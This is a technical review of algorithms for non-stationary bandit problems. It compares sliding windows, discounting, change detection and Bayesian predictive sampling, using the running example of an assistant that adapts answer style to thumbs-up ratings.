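Forgetting also increases regret when nothing changes. *Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms* (2025) simulated a completely stable environment over a long horizon and found that the regret of D-UCB grew linearly. The discount factor keeps the bonus from shrinking to zero, so the learner keeps trying inferior options long after it has found the best one. The study calls this a fundamental failure of discounting and describes the sliding window as robust. But a fixed-length window also forces the learner to keep checking, like the assistant with its 19 detailed answers in every 1,000. The bonus in D-UCB is twice as large as in SW-UCB. That alone leads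 to about four times as many checks for a given memory, which may explain part of the difference.

Continuing to check options that looked worse can also limit losses when the best option changes. Garivier and Moulines compare a learner's regret over T rounds in a stable environment with its average regret in similar environments where an inferior option becomes the best one for a while. That average is at least of order T divided by the regret in the stable environment. UCB without forgetting loses only about log T when nothing changes, so it can lose as much as T/log T when something does. For 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants, these losses are about 12 and 8,700. To keep the larger loss as small as possible, a learner has to accept about √T, or 316, in both cases.

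### Options that share features

An assistant rarely chooses between just two styles. Its answers differ in length, tone, number of examples and so on, and a rating for one answer is evidence about others that resemble it. Cheung and colleagues designed their sliding window for this case. Their learner fits a weight for each of d features to the last w rounds by regularized least squares, the usual way of fitting a linear formula to data. It then adds a bonus that is larger for combinations of features it has seldom tried. By their analysis, the regret is of order

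w × V + d × T/√w

As before, the first term is the error from stale data and the second is the error from noise. The tuned window and the rate of order T^(2/3) described earlier follow from their sum.

The first term is wrong. Cheung and colleagues argue that old ratings can bias the fitted weights by no more than the total drift within the window. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) reported an error in their proof that three later papers had copied. In *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) traced the error to a step that assumes a product of two matrices is symmetric, and constructed a sequence of choices for which the step fails. The step is sound for K separate options because each option's average depends only on its own ratings.

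The correction by Zhao and colleagues multiplies the guarantee's stale-data term by √(d × w). This weakens the guarantee from order T^(2/3) to order d^(7/8) × V^(1/4) × T^(3/4) and shortens the memory that minimizes it from (d × T/V)^(2/3) to d^(1/4) × √(T/V). For ten features, 100,000 rounds and V = 1, the recommended memory drops from 10,000 rounds to about 560. Zhao and colleagues are not sure whether the weaker rate is a property of these learners or only of the proof, so the right memory may lie between the two.

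They also show that plain periodic restarts achieve the same guarantee as the window and discounting, with less computation. To avoid guessing V, they adapt a method from Cheung and colleagues in which a second bandit algorithm chooses a memory length for each block of rounds and uses the reward earned in that block as feedback. With 100,000 rounds, there are about ten candidate lengths, each twice as long as the last. This method reaches the same T^(3/4) rate without knowledge of V, but the memory length is no longer fixed.

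The guarantee for discounted learners was still T^(3/4) in January 2026. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*, simplified the discounted learner, reduced its dependence on the number of features, and extended the T^(3/4) guarantee to yes-or-no feedback such as thumbs-ups. They prefer discounting in practice because real environments often drift gradually, and they cite experiments in which soft weighting does better than hard restarts. However, they report that the best guarantee belongs to a learner that restarts only when a test detects too much change. It reaches the T^(2/3) rate without requiring V as an input, as long as the set of options stays the same.

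### What a single breakpoint can do

The guarantees so far suggest that a well-tuned window is nearly optimal. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, a paper they have since revised, prove that for environments with very few changes it is not. However the designer sets the window, there is an environment with at most one breakpoint in which SW-UCB has

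dynamic regret ≥ (1/20) × min{T, (K × ln T)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)}

An older algorithm, EXP3.S, chooses options at random, with probabilities that depend on past rewards and are never allowed to fall too low. It keeps its regret to the order of √(K × T × ln(KT)) in all such environments. A rate of about T^(1/2) in the horizon T is therefore achievable, but SW-UCB can't do better than T^(2/3).

Mendelson and Tadmor call the mechanism behind their proofs belief inertia. Feedback from before a change leaves the learner with a ranking of the options, and it may need a lot of new evidence to overturn that ranking. Their simplest example is explore-then-commit, a learner that tries each option m times and then uses the one with the best average forever. Suppose option B gives a reward of 1 and option A gives 0 during the trials, and the two swap as soon as the trials end. With 100 rounds and ten trials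 of each option, the learner loses ten rewards by trying A and another 80 because it keeps choosing B after the swap.

Their second example is ε-greedy, which picks a random option with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the best average reward. Suppose option 1 always gives a reward of 1/2, while option 2 gives 0 in the first half of the horizon and 1 in the second. Option 2's average reaches 1/2 only once the learner has explored it as often after the change as before. Because the two halves are equally long, the learner has at most an even chance of exploring it more often than that. A higher ε adds 1s faster after the change, but it also adds more 0s before it. Mendelson and Tadmor prove a loss of at least T/8 for every value of ε.

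These two learners keep their whole history, so a defender of fixed schedules could reply that the examples only show why forgetting is necessary. The proof for SW-UCB addresses this objection by using one environment for short windows and another for long ones.

Short windows do badly in a stable environment where one option is slightly better than the rest. As old trials leave the window, the bonuses of the inferior options grow. If the gap is small enough, of order √(K × ln(τ)/τ), the best option can have the highest index only when at least 15% of the trials in the current window used inferior options. The learner therefore loses reward on the order of T × √(K × ln(τ)/τ) over the horizon.

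Long windows cause belief inertia. Take two options and a window of 2,000 rounds. Both options pay 0 for the first 42 rounds, so SW-UCB tries each of them 21 times. From round 43, one option pays 1 and the other pays 0.85. The indices are tied at that point, so for at least one of the two ways to assign the new rewards, the learner picks the worse option with probability at least one half. If it does, that option's average rises by more than its bonus shrinks. The better option still has 21 zeros and the same low index as before, so the learner doesn't try it again until the zeros begin to leave the window. By then it has lost about 290 in reward. In general, this loss grows in proportion to the window length τ.

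A shorter window reduces the second loss and raises the first. The two losses are equal when τ is of order T^(2/3), and the total loss is then also of order T^(2/3).

### Why the older guarantee still holds

Garivier and Moulines proved that SW-UCB makes only about √(T × log T) wrong choices when breakpoints are few, which seems to contradict the new result. The two theorems differ in what they hold fixed. In the older one, the smallest gap between options is a constant, and the horizon grows. The gap enters through the factor C, and the main part of the loss is

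(K − 1) × T × ln(τ) / (gap × τ)

This expression grows as the gap shrinks. Mendelson and Tadmor let the gap depend on T and τ, so a designer with a longer horizon faces a smaller gap. Putting their gap into the formula gives T × √(K × ln(τ)/τ), the same as their lower bound for short windows. With the window that Garivier and Moulines recommend for one breakpoint, the worst-case loss is then of order T^(3/4), worse than the T^(2/3) of the best window.

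A designer's choice between the theorems depends on which differences in approval matter. If users approve of one style at least 20 percentage points more often than the other, the older guarantee is relevant. If the options may be almost equally good, each wrong choice loses little approval, but SW-UCB makes so many that the total loss is larger.

It is less clear how much this matters at realistic horizons. For two options and 100,000 rounds, Mendelson and Tadmor's lower bound is about 300, while the guarantee for EXP3.S, with the constants Garivier and Moulines quote, is about 4,500. The lower bound for SW-UCB exceeds the EXP3.S guarantee only after more than a trillion rounds. Both figures may be far from the true losses, so the difference could appear much sooner, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does. In Garivier and Moulines's simulations over 10,000 rounds, SW-UCB and D-UCB both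 had lower regret than a tuned EXP3.S.

The theorem also covers only the standard sliding window. Mendelson and Tadmor leave open how the loss depends on the number of options and what happens with several breakpoints, and they prove no such bound for discounting or restarts. Periodic restarts probably have a similar weakness, since a learner that clears its records every τ rounds must also rediscover a small advantage each time. A designer who expects one change in 100,000 rounds must choose a memory short enough to adapt to it, and the learner performs worse because of that short memory in all the rounds when nothing is changing.

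## The case for keeping learned behavior until a change is detected

Designers who fix a memory length are guessing how fast people will change, usually without good evidence. A fixed memory length also keeps reducing reward while people stay the same. With the window of 1,000 rounds from the earlier example, the assistant loses about 760 thumbs-ups to repeated checks over 100,000 rounds in which nothing changes. With the same index and no forgetting, it writes about 41 detailed answers and loses about 17 thumbs-ups.

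The learner can instead keep its whole record and discard it only when a statistical test detects a change. A long stable period then makes the learner more accurate, and in principle the designer doesn't need to know V or L. The designer can also look up which ratings triggered each revision.

### Learning the window length

In bandit-over-bandit, the method from Cheung and colleagues mentioned earlier, a second bandit algorithm picks the window length for each block of rounds. This is a halfway step because the method still uses a sliding window but learns how long the window should be. The second algorithm, EXP3, picks lengths at random, favoring those that have earned high rewards. Each block starts with a fresh sliding-window learner.

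For two options and 100,000 rounds, the recommended blocks are about 500 rounds long, with eight candidate windows of between 1 and 500 rounds. This gives EXP3 only about 200 blocks to learn from. For V = 1, the memory rule recommends a window of 2,700 rounds, which doesn't fit in a 500-round block, but longer blocks would leave EXP3 with fewer to learn from. The best compromise has dynamic regret of order (V + 1)^(1/4) × T^(3/4), leaving out the number of options. For V = 1, this is about 6,700, compared with about 2,200 for the V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) that a designer who knows V can achieve. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, note that choosing among several learners in this way can work very well with full information but is suboptimal with partial information. A bandit problem gives only partial information, because each block shows only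 how well the window in use performed.

Learning the window can still be worthwhile. A designer who doesn't know V could use a fixed window of order T^(2/3), but its regret guarantee grows in proportion to V + 1 and becomes useless when V reaches about T^(1/3), or 46 for 100,000 rounds. Cheung and colleagues simulated two options whose average rewards rose and fell in opposite waves, with V = T^(1/3), and found that bandit-over-bandit had much lower regret than the plain sliding window.

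### Testing for a change

Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics concerned with noticing a change after few observations while rarely raising a false alarm. One of its standard tools is the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test. It splits an option's n ratings at every possible point k and checks whether two separate averages fit them much better than one. For thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, the statistic is

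k × kl(m₁, m) + (n − k) × kl(m₂, m), where kl(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages before and after the split, and m is the average of all n ratings. The test signals a change if the statistic reaches a threshold for any k. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the threshold ln(n^(3/2) × √T) in its experiments.

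Suppose approval of terse answers drops from 80% to 40%, and T is 100,000. Ignoring noise, the delays are as follows.

| Ratings before the change | New ratings until the GLR test detects it | Delay for a learner that follows the complete average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 52 | 10,000 |

When an agent forgets at a fixed rate, the time it takes to correct a mistake doesn't grow with its time in service. The GLR test has nearly the same advantage without discarding anything before a change is detected, because it uses the old ratings as a baseline for the new ones. But small changes take much longer to detect. After 10,000 ratings, detecting a drop from 80% to 75% takes about 3,800 new ones.

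The test needs fresh ratings, so it can't reveal an improvement in a style that the assistant has stopped using. AdSwitch, an algorithm by Auer, Gajane and Ortner, therefore checks dropped options at random moments. According to *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019), AdSwitch first draws a change size Δ, with larger sizes more likely. It then tries the option on the order of 1/Δ² times in a row, which is enough to reveal a change of that size. Ignoring constants, that means about 6 tries for a change of 0.4 and 400 for one of 0.05. AdSwitch uses the number of changes detected so far in place of the unknown L, so it checks more often as it detects more changes. After any detected change, it restarts learning for all options.

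*Fast Change Identification in Multi-Play Bandits and its Applications in Wireless Networks* (2022) gives AdSwitch's regret guarantee as order √(K × L × T × log T) for K options, L breakpoints and T rounds, with no condition on the number of changes. With two options, one breakpoint and 100,000 rounds, the expression is about 1,500. According to *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022), AdSwitch was the first algorithm to achieve near-optimal regret without knowing how many changes to expect.

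### MASTER and its copies at several time scales

AdSwitch is specialized for separate options. Wei and Luo designed MASTER to wrap many kinds of learners, including those for options that share features. The wrapped learner must produce an optimistic estimate of the best available reward in every round, as UCB does with its highest index.

MASTER works in blocks of 2ⁿ rounds. One copy of the learner covers the whole block, and MASTER adds shorter copies at random. In a block of 1,024 rounds, for example, each of the four stretches of 256 rounds gets its own copy with probability 1/2, and each of the 16 stretches of 64 rounds gets one with probability 1/4. In each round, the shortest copy that covers the round makes the choice and learns from the result, while the others pause. The short copies start without a history, so they try options the long copy has stopped choosing. They are meant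 to detect large changes quickly, while longer copies detect smaller ones.

Two tests decide when to restart:

- When a copy ends, MASTER compares its average reward with the lowest optimistic estimate in the block so far. If the reward is much higher, some option has become better than the learner considered possible.
- After every round, MASTER compares the average reward since the start of the block with the average optimistic estimate. If the reward is much lower, the options in use have become worse.

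Up to logarithmic factors, Wei and Luo's guarantee is

dynamic regret ≤ min{√(L × T), V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + √T}

without knowledge of L or V. (They count stable stretches, so their L is one more than the number of breakpoints.) For learners with shared features, this improves on fixed schedules. Wei and Luo report that windows, discounting and periodic restarts reach at best L^(1/3) × T^(2/3) there, even with L known. Wang (2022), in *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback*, extended the approach to choices from a continuous range, such as the length of an answer, when the reward curve is smooth and has a single peak.

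### Ignoring changes that do no harm

A detector that reacts to every change will restart too often. If approval of detailed answers rises from 40% to 60% while terse answers stay at 80%, the assistant should carry on as before. Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, therefore count only changes after which no option is safe to keep. An option becomes unsafe once there is an interval from round s₁ to round s₂ in which

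Σₜ (best average in round t − the option's average in round t) ≥ √(K × (s₂ − s₁))

The right-hand side is roughly what a learner would lose anyway by learning the options from scratch over that many rounds. A significant shift occurs when every option has become unsafe since the last such shift.

In the original example, detailed answers are already unsafe by round 50. Terse answers become unsafe within about 12 rounds after the swap, and a significant shift occurs only then. If the user's taste swapped back sooner, the change would not count as a significant shift. With a gap of 5 percentage points instead of 40, terse answers would remain safe for about 800 rounds.

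Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm, META, picks at random among the options it has not ruled out. It drops an option whose accumulated reward has fallen too far behind another's, and restarts when none are left. It also runs occasional replays, periods in which all options are candidates again. Longer replays can reveal smaller differences in reward between options, but they start less often. In each round, a replay of length m starts with probability 1/√(m × rounds since the last restart). After 10,000 rounds without a restart, that probability is 1 in 400 for a replay of 16 rounds and 1 in 1,600 for one of 256 rounds.

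Writing L̃ for the number of significant shifts, META's regret is at most

C × log³(T) × √((L̃ + 1) × K × T)

and also at most C × log³(T) × (√(KT) + (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)). META needs no advance knowledge of the changes, and they don't have to be large or far apart. L̃ is never larger than the number of times the best option changes, which can itself be much smaller than L. Suk and Kpotufe note that *A New Look at Dynamic Regret* independently reached a square-root rate that counts only changes of the best option.

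### Detection at realistic horizons

Rates like these leave out constants and powers of log T. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, put them back in for MASTER. For its second test to trigger a restart, the average reward must fall short of the optimistic estimate by at least

18 × (log₂ T + 1) × ln(T/δ) / √T

where δ is a failure probability below 1. For 100,000 rounds, the required shortfall is at least 11.5. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the actual shortfall can never exceed 1. The threshold for the first test is three times as high.

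Gerogiannis and colleagues conclude that MASTER's detection can't work in fewer than 1.24 billion rounds, or 143 billion for two options with the settings that Wei and Luo propose. The 1.24 billion comes from the first test, but their formulas allow the second to trigger from about 80 million rounds in the most favorable case. No single user will give that many ratings, though a service that pools feedback from millions of users might collect them.

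The regret guarantee has the same problem. With constants included, the bound for T rounds is at least 24 × (log₂ T + 1) × ln T × √T × (1 + 15 × ln T). For 100,000 rounds, that is about 270 million, although a learner can't lose more than 100,000 in that time. The bound stays above the maximum possible loss until T reaches 4 × 10¹⁴.

Gerogiannis and colleagues also simulated five options over 100,000 rounds, with 4,000 runs per setting, and varied the number and timing of the breakpoints. In some settings, a random selection of options changed by 0.1 to 0.4. In others, the worst option became the best by a margin of 0.005 to 0.05. MASTER declared no changes in any setting, and its regret was close to that of a learner that restarted at random in 5% of rounds. A learner with a GLR test did much better. With ten evenly spaced breakpoints, it declared 8.3 changes on average when the changes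 were large, but only 1.2 when they were small. Versions without forced checks of neglected options often had even lower regret.

*DARLING* (2026) raises a more basic objection. It reports an error in the proof of MASTER's guarantee and doubts there is an easy fix. Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) say the error invalidates the published proof. Wang's extension relies on the same guarantee, so it is in doubt too. AdSwitch and META have their own proofs.

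META's guarantee is also weak at this horizon. For two options, one significant shift and 100,000 rounds, log³(T) is about 1,500, so the bound exceeds 900,000 even with C = 1. Suk and Kpotufe describe a modified threshold that reduces the logarithmic factors. This lowers the bound to about 19,000 with C = 1, below the trivial limit of 100,000.

Detection Augmented Learning (DAL), the subject of the 2026 paper, wraps around an existing learner, as MASTER does. DAL applies a GLR or similar test directly to the ratings, whereas MASTER looks for violations of the learner's regret bound. *DAL* (2025), an earlier version of the work, emphasizes this difference. DAL also tries each option in a chosen set at regular intervals and restarts the learner after any detected change. In simulations with 50,000 rounds, it had lower regret than its competitors in nine kinds of bandit problem, and its lead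 was largest when stable periods were long.

Gerogiannis and colleagues also tested DAL on steady random drift, against a discounting learner that received the true amount of drift. At the lowest drift rates, the discounting learner had 3.4 times DAL's regret in one type of problem and 7.3 times in another. As drift increased, the discounting learner came to have lower regret than DAL in two of the three types. They suggest that slow drift looks like a stable environment until the accumulated change is large enough to detect, whereas fast drift makes old estimates wrong before DAL can restart reliably.

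DAL's theoretical guarantee requires changes to be detectable and far enough apart. For two options and 100,000 rounds, the prescribed interval between forced checks is about 119,000 rounds and the first change must come later than that, so the guarantee covers no change within the 100,000 rounds. The experiments did not enforce this condition, and in problems with finitely many options the detectors used ratings from the learner's ordinary choices as well as from forced checks. The evidence for DAL at realistic horizons is therefore experimental.

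### The price of vigilance

An agent that uses change detection still needs to keep checking neglected options. Garivier and Moulines showed that a learner losing only about log T over T rounds in a stable environment can lose on the order of T/log T once breakpoints occur.

The proof places the improvement in a random stretch of rounds. For the assistant that writes 41 detailed answers in 100,000 rounds, this stretch is about 3,800 rounds long if approval of detailed answers temporarily rises from 40% to 95%. Before it reacts to any change, the assistant would write only one or two detailed answers in such a stretch on average, which is too few to discover the improvement reliably. A more sensitive test wouldn't help, because it would have no more ratings to use. By the constants in the proof, the assistant loses about 360 thumbs-ups on average.

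Zhang works out the exact tradeoff, up to constants, for the noiseless example described earlier, in which an option that pays 1/2 − g may rise permanently to 1/2 + g while the favorite always pays 1/2. There can be n such options, but at most one of them improves, and the learner knows everything except whether, when and where this will happen. If it may lose at most r on average when nothing changes, the smallest achievable worst-case loss when something does is of order

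min{g × T, g × √(n × T) + g² × n × T / (r + g × n)}

With two options, n is 1. For a gap g of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives these values, constants omitted:

| Loss allowed if nothing changes | Average rounds between checks | Worst-case loss if the other option improves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No checks | 5,000 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1,717 |
| 10 | 500 | 288 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 |

Raising the allowed loss from 1 to 50 therefore cuts the loss after a change from about 1,700 to about 100. With constants included, the checking policy in Zhang's proof has bounds of 2,501 and 100 in these two cases. Beyond an allowed loss of 50, more checks help little because they lose about as much reward as they save. The same tradeoff applies, up to constants, if the improvement is only temporary.

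Based on the table, the higher rate of checking lowers expected loss if the chance of a change is above about 3%, assuming any change comes at the worst possible time. Setting the rate well therefore still requires some idea of how likely people are to change. AdSwitch and META don't need that estimate, but they lose on the order of √T, up to logarithmic factors, even when nothing changes. A well-tuned window loses about as much when breakpoints are few and gaps are clear, so the main advantage of detection is that it doesn't depend on correct tuning.

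A learner that doesn't know the amount of drift is still at a disadvantage. No single learner can match the best noiseless rate for every V, and Zhang proves that the worst-case shortfall is a factor of at least order (T/K)^(1/4).

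## The case for weighing feedback by how long it will stay true

The guarantees so far hold for the worst pattern of change that a budget allows. But users don't change their tastes in whatever way would hurt an assistant most, and a designer often knows something about how tastes do change. A Bayesian learner starts with that knowledge in the form of a model, which gives a probability to each way rewards could change over time, and it updates these probabilities after each rating. The model determines how long a rating stays useful, which can differ between options.

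### The best weight for a new rating

In the simplest model of this kind, the user's approval of terse answers follows a random walk. It takes a small random step up or down in every round, with variance v. Each rating equals the current approval plus noise with variance s. The learner corrects its estimate by a fraction α of each surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (rating − old estimate)

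The best α comes from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements. It depends only on the ratio λ = v/s. To derive it, measure all variances in units of s, so that the noise has variance 1 and each step has variance λ. Suppose the old estimate has error variance P just before a rating arrives. The best way to combine the two is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which gives the rating a weight of α = P/(P + 1). The combined estimate also has an error variance of P/(P + 1), or α. The next step of the walk adds λ, so P = α + λ when the next rating arrives. In the long run P settles, and substituting it gives

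α² + λα − λ = 0, so α = (−λ + √(λ² + 4λ))/2

For small λ, α is close to √λ. The table applies this to thumbs-ups when approval is near 50%, where s is 0.25. The last column gives the memory length from the earlier worst-case rule, omitting constants, for two options that both drift this way.

| λ | Typical step per round | Weight α | Memory length 1/α | Worst-case memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 percentage points | 0.095 | about 10 | 9 |
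| 0.0001 | 0.5 points | 0.010 | about 100 | 40 |
| 0.000001 | 0.05 points | 0.001 | about 1,000 | 185 |

When tastes drift slowly, the Bayesian memory is much longer than the worst-case rule's. Random steps partly cancel, so 100 steps of half a point typically move approval by 5 points. The worst-case rule also allows for all 100 steps going the same way, which would move approval by 50 points.

*Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (Donker van Heel and Shephard, 2025) shows that the settled filter is an exponentially weighted average with a discount factor of 1 − α. Discounted UCB uses the same average, but here the discount factor comes from a model of the user. The match holds only for an option that is rated in every round. Suppose λ is 0.0001 and the assistant returns to detailed answers after 1,000 rounds without giving one. By then, discounted UCB has reduced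 the weight on the old ratings to almost nothing, so the first new rating gets over 99% of the weight. The Kalman filter gives it about 10%, because although the old estimate is probably off by about 17 points, a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down is far less precise.

The assistant can also use a different λ for each preference it tracks. A user's wish for sources may last for months, while a wish for short answers may last for one busy afternoon. With λ = 0.0001 for the first, a rating loses half its weight in 69 rounds, and with λ = 0.01 for the second, it does so in seven. Swapping the two values raises the squared error of each estimate about fivefold.

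### Why drift and noise call for opposite responses

An agent should revise its behavior faster when feedback drifts more and more slowly when feedback is noisier. If the ratio of drift variance to noise variance, λ, starts at 0.01, quadrupling the drift variance raises the revision rate α from 0.095 to 0.18, while quadrupling the noise variance lowers it to 0.049. But drift and noise both make ratings harder to predict, so a learner that attributes every prediction error to drift will revise faster when its raters become careless, even though it should slow down.

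The order of the ratings helps distinguish drift from noise. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, point out that drift makes consecutive outcomes more alike, while noise makes them less alike. Their model estimates both from the outcomes alone, and in simulations it raised its learning rate under drift and lowered it under noise. Thumbs-up ratings make this somewhat easier, because the average of a yes-or-no rating determines its variance. At 80% approval, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

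Psychologists call this drift "volatility" and have tested whether people adjust their learning to it. *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007) reported that people assess volatility optimally and adjust their decisions to it. In a small sample described in *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, the average learning rate rose from 0.39 without volatility to 0.75 when volatility was high. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* reports no significant effect of volatility in one analysis, possibly because the stable and volatile blocks differed in length.

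The evidence on noise is more mixed. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, had 2,532 people guess the position of a hidden bird from the bags it dropped. The experimenters separately varied how much the bird moved and how much wind blew the bags off course. On average, people learned faster when the bird moved more and slower when the wind was stronger. But 349 clearly responded to wind as if the bird had moved, and 315 made the opposite mistake. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, used a task in which drift and noise produced a similar range of outcomes, so people could tell them apart only by the order of the outcomes. The 70 participants adapted to drift but not consistently to noise. A Bayesian model with deliberately coarse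 estimates of both behaved similarly, which suggests that people partly mistake noise for drift.

### An oracle no learner could match

Some Bayesian researchers also object to dynamic regret because its benchmark, or oracle, uses averages that may change again before any learner could discover them. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, by Yueyang Liu, Xu Kuang and Benjamin Van Roy, gives this example.

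A safe option pays 1 with probability 0.8 in every round. A risky option has a success rate of either 0 or 1. In each round, it has probability q of getting a new rate, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The oracle takes the risky option whenever its rate is 1, which is half the time, so it earns an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 per round.

If q is 1, the risky option works like a fair coin flip. Earlier payoffs don't help predict the next one, so the best learner always takes the safe option and earns 0.8 per round. Its dynamic regret is 0.1 × T, or 10,000 over 100,000 rounds, even though it makes no mistakes and nothing it could observe ever changes. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy call environments with q close to 1 nearly stationary, and show that an optimal agent's dynamic regret approaches 0.1 × T as q approaches 1.

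The best learner already loses this much at q = 0.4. After paying 1, the risky option pays 1 again with probability 1 − q/2. This is above 0.8 only if q is below 0.4, so for any larger q there is no point in trying the risky option. For smaller q, the best policy is to stay with the risky option while it pays and, after a failure, to wait a while before trying it again. The table gives the results for a learner that knows q.

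| Chance of a fresh rate per round | Oracle's reward per round | Best learner's reward per round | Dynamic regret over 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 6,600 |
| 40% or more | 0.90 | 0.80 | 10,000 |

The objection therefore matters most when rewards change within a few rounds. When q is 1%, the best learner's gain over always playing safe is four-fifths of the oracle's, and dynamic regret is a reasonable measure.

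Another problem at q = 1 is that the same payoffs fit two descriptions of the risky option. Its average can be described as jumping between 0 and 1 or as staying at 0.5. Under the first description, V is about T/2 and the best learner's regret is 0.1 × T. Under the second, V and the regret are both zero. A designer who used the first description in the worst-case memory rule would get a memory of two rounds. A learner that restarted every two rounds would try each option once and earn 0.65 per round, the same as choosing at random. The worst-case theorem is still true here, but a lower bound proportional to T doesn't help the designer decide what to do.

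Smooth drift can create the same gap. In another example from the paper, the oracle earns about 1.07 per round and the best learner in the limiting case earns 0.8.

### Predictive sampling

*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) uses the same idea to design a learner. The design starts from Thompson sampling, a popular Bayesian method. In each round, the method samples the options' average rewards from their current probability distribution and picks the option with the highest sampled value. An option whose average reward is uncertain sometimes gets a high value, so the learner tries it and gains information about it. This is wasteful if that information will no longer be true in the next round.

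In their illustration, a player chooses between two coins each round and earns a dollar for heads. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal chance. Before each new toss, there is a 99% chance that the game replaces the second coin with a new one of the same kind. Thompson sampling draws "always heads" for the second coin at least 49.5% of the time and then tosses that coin. It earns at most 75 cents per round on average, while always tossing the first coin would earn 99 cents.

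Predictive sampling adds a step:

1. Draw a plausible sequence of all future rewards from current beliefs.
2. Work out what each option's average reward would be now if those future rewards were known to be correct.
3. Pick the option with the highest result.

Future tosses of the second coin reveal little about the present one, because the game will probably have replaced it by then. The learner's estimate for the second coin stays between 24.5% and 75.5% whatever sequence it draws, so the learner always tosses the first coin. If an option's average reward never changes, future rewards reveal that average completely, and predictive sampling behaves exactly like Thompson sampling.

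Liu and colleagues also tested predictive sampling on two options whose averages wander around a long-run level. The fast option had a level of 0.65 and kept only 10% of its deviation from that level from one round to the next. The slow option had a level of 0.55 and kept 99%. By their formula, before any ratings come in, predictive sampling draws its estimate with 90% of the variance that Thompson sampling would use for the slow option, and 0.7% for the fast one. It therefore explores mainly the slow option, where what it learns stays true for longer. Over 2,000 rounds it collected more reward than discounted UCB, sliding-window UCB, a learner that restarts periodically, and Thompson sampling that assumes no change. It also explored less than the three methods designed for drift.

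The comparison favored predictive sampling in two ways. First, it received the true parameters of the drift, except that the simulation cut rewards off at 0 and 1. Second, the two UCB methods used settings from formulas based on the number of breakpoints. When averages change every round, those formulas give a window of five or six rounds and a discounting memory of four, which are far too short for an option that changes as slowly as the second one.

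The theoretical guarantee uses a different oracle, which sees all future rewards but doesn't know the current average. In the example with q = 1, this oracle can do no better than the learner. Regret against it is at most of order

√(K × T × total predictive information)

Predictive information measures how much each round's rewards reveal about later rewards, beyond what earlier rounds already revealed. If the averages never change, total predictive information is limited, and regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T. If every option gets a fresh average in every round, there is nothing to learn, and the bound on regret is zero. Between these extremes, predictive information usually grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound. Liu and colleagues prove that every learner's regret grows this way in at least one environment of this type.

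The guarantee is more useful when change is fast. With a safe coin that lands heads 90% of the time and a second coin that the game replaces with probability 0.99, the bound is about 0.0085 per round. But Liu and colleagues could use it to prove an advantage over choosing at random only when the replacement probability was above 0.78, and over Thompson sampling only when it was above 0.85. They also describe a case in which how long information lasts has little effect on predictive sampling. If rewards are noiseless and an option's average changes every τ rounds, predictive sampling explores that option about as often as Thompson sampling does, whatever τ is.

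### When the model of change is wrong

A defender of worst-case methods can reply that the designer isn't given a correct model of the user. This does only limited harm to the estimates themselves. If the designer misjudges the size of the typical step by a factor of four, the squared error slightly more than doubles. This holds whether the guess was too high or too low, so the random-walk model doesn't support the earlier advice to err on the side of a short memory.

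Misjudging how steps combine does more harm. Suppose approval falls by half a point each round, from 80% to 30% over 100 rounds, and the learner uses the 100-round memory that suits random steps of that size. Its final estimate is 31 points too high, whereas its typical error would be 5 points if the random-walk model were right. With the worst-case memory of 40 rounds, the error is 18 points under the steady fall and typically 6 under the random walk. The shorter memory therefore adds one point of error if the model is right and removes 13 if approval is falling steadily.

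*Gradient-based filtering under misspecification* (Donker van Heel, Lange and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on the average squared error of a broad class of filters, even when their model is wrong. The proof requires mild conditions, including that the quantity that fits the data best moves in steps of limited variance. The guarantee is strongest for implicit filters, which compute each correction at the updated estimate. Explicit filters compute it at the old estimate and need further conditions. Those conditions failed in seven of nine simulated settings, and explicit filters became unstable and sometimes diverged when the true quantity moved a lot.

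These limits apply to a learner that receives an observation in every round. A learner that chooses what to try can get stuck with a wrong model. Suppose the first coin lands heads 80% of the time, and the designer believes that the game replaces the second coin with probability 0.99 per round, but the game never replaces that coin, which always lands heads. Predictive sampling values the second coin at 75.5% at most, so it never tosses that coin and gets no evidence against the model. Over 100,000 rounds, it loses 20,000 heads. A sliding-window learner would have found the better coin early, because its bonus makes it keep trying both coins. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the parameters of change from past data, but those estimates require data on the options the learner avoids.

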